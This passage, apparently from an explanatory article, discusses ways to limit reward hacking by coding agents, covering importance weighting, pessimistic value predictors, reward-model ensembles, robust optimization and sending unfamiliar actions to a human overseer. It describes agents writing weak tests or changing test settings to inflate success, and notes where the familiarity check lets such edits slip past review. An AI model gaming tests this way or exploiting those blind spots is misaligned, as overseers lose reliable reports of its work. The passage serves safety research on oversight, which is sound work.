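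They had good reason to flatten the weights. With 10,000 training cases, only 10 would open with weak tests, and full importance weighting would give those 10 half of the total weight. The estimate for B would have a standard error of about 0.15. By the usual formula, n/(1 + χ²), the whole dataset would have an effective sample size of about 40 cases.

Weighting also cannot supply missing cases. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so the ratio is always defined, but most responses never appear in a finite dataset. And weighting makes the predictor fit the labels for B more closely, whether they are right or wrong, so a crude predictor would lose whatever protection it had against an inflated label.

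### Lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions

A *pessimistic* predictor subtracts a margin from each estimate that grows with its uncertainty. In the example with twenty actions, a margin of one typical error would leave the best-looking unfamiliar action at about 0.51 and the best-looking familiar one at about 0.61, so the agent would usually choose correctly.

However, the predictor also has to estimate its own uncertainty. A common approach is to train several predictors on the same data from different random starting points and use the lowest estimate, or the average minus some multiple of the spread. This works when their estimates differ for unfamiliar actions. But if all of them learned that writing tests leads to success, they may all overrate weak tests by the same amount. According to the title of a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and others, which Ackermann and colleagues cite, ensembles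 of reward models "Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking". An ensemble also doesn't help with inflated labels, because every member fits the same inflated numbers.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends Laidlaw and colleagues' framework with robust optimization, which means choosing the option whose worst case is best. Applying this rule strictly to a value predictor would mean giving an untried action the lowest value the data allow, which is 0 if the action is entirely unfamiliar. This would block untried setup actions, but also good ideas that the trusted policy never tried, such as restructuring the program.

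### Asking the overseer about unfamiliar cases

The developer can instead let the predictor handle familiar cases and send unfamiliar ones to the overseer. Unlike a pessimistic predictor, an overseer who understands the restructured program can approve it. The overseer judges the action before seeing the outcome, so this also keeps part of what Farquhar and colleagues wanted from human approval, with much less review.

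Software then has to decide which cases are unfamiliar. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio w with a classifier trained to tell the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. But w is only about 1 for weak tests until the agent starts to favour them, so a rule based on w would react late. A rule based on rarity in the training data would flag B from the start. If the agent still writes weak tests in 1 of 1,000 cases, the overseer has few to review, and withholding approval at that point could stop the agent from ever moving towards B. The overseer's verdicts can also be used as training labels.

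How well this works depends on the overseer's ability to recognize a setup action. The familiarity check can also fail, since it may not distinguish a change to the test settings from any other edit to a configuration file. An action that was common in the training data never reaches the overseer, even if undetected hacks inflated its label.
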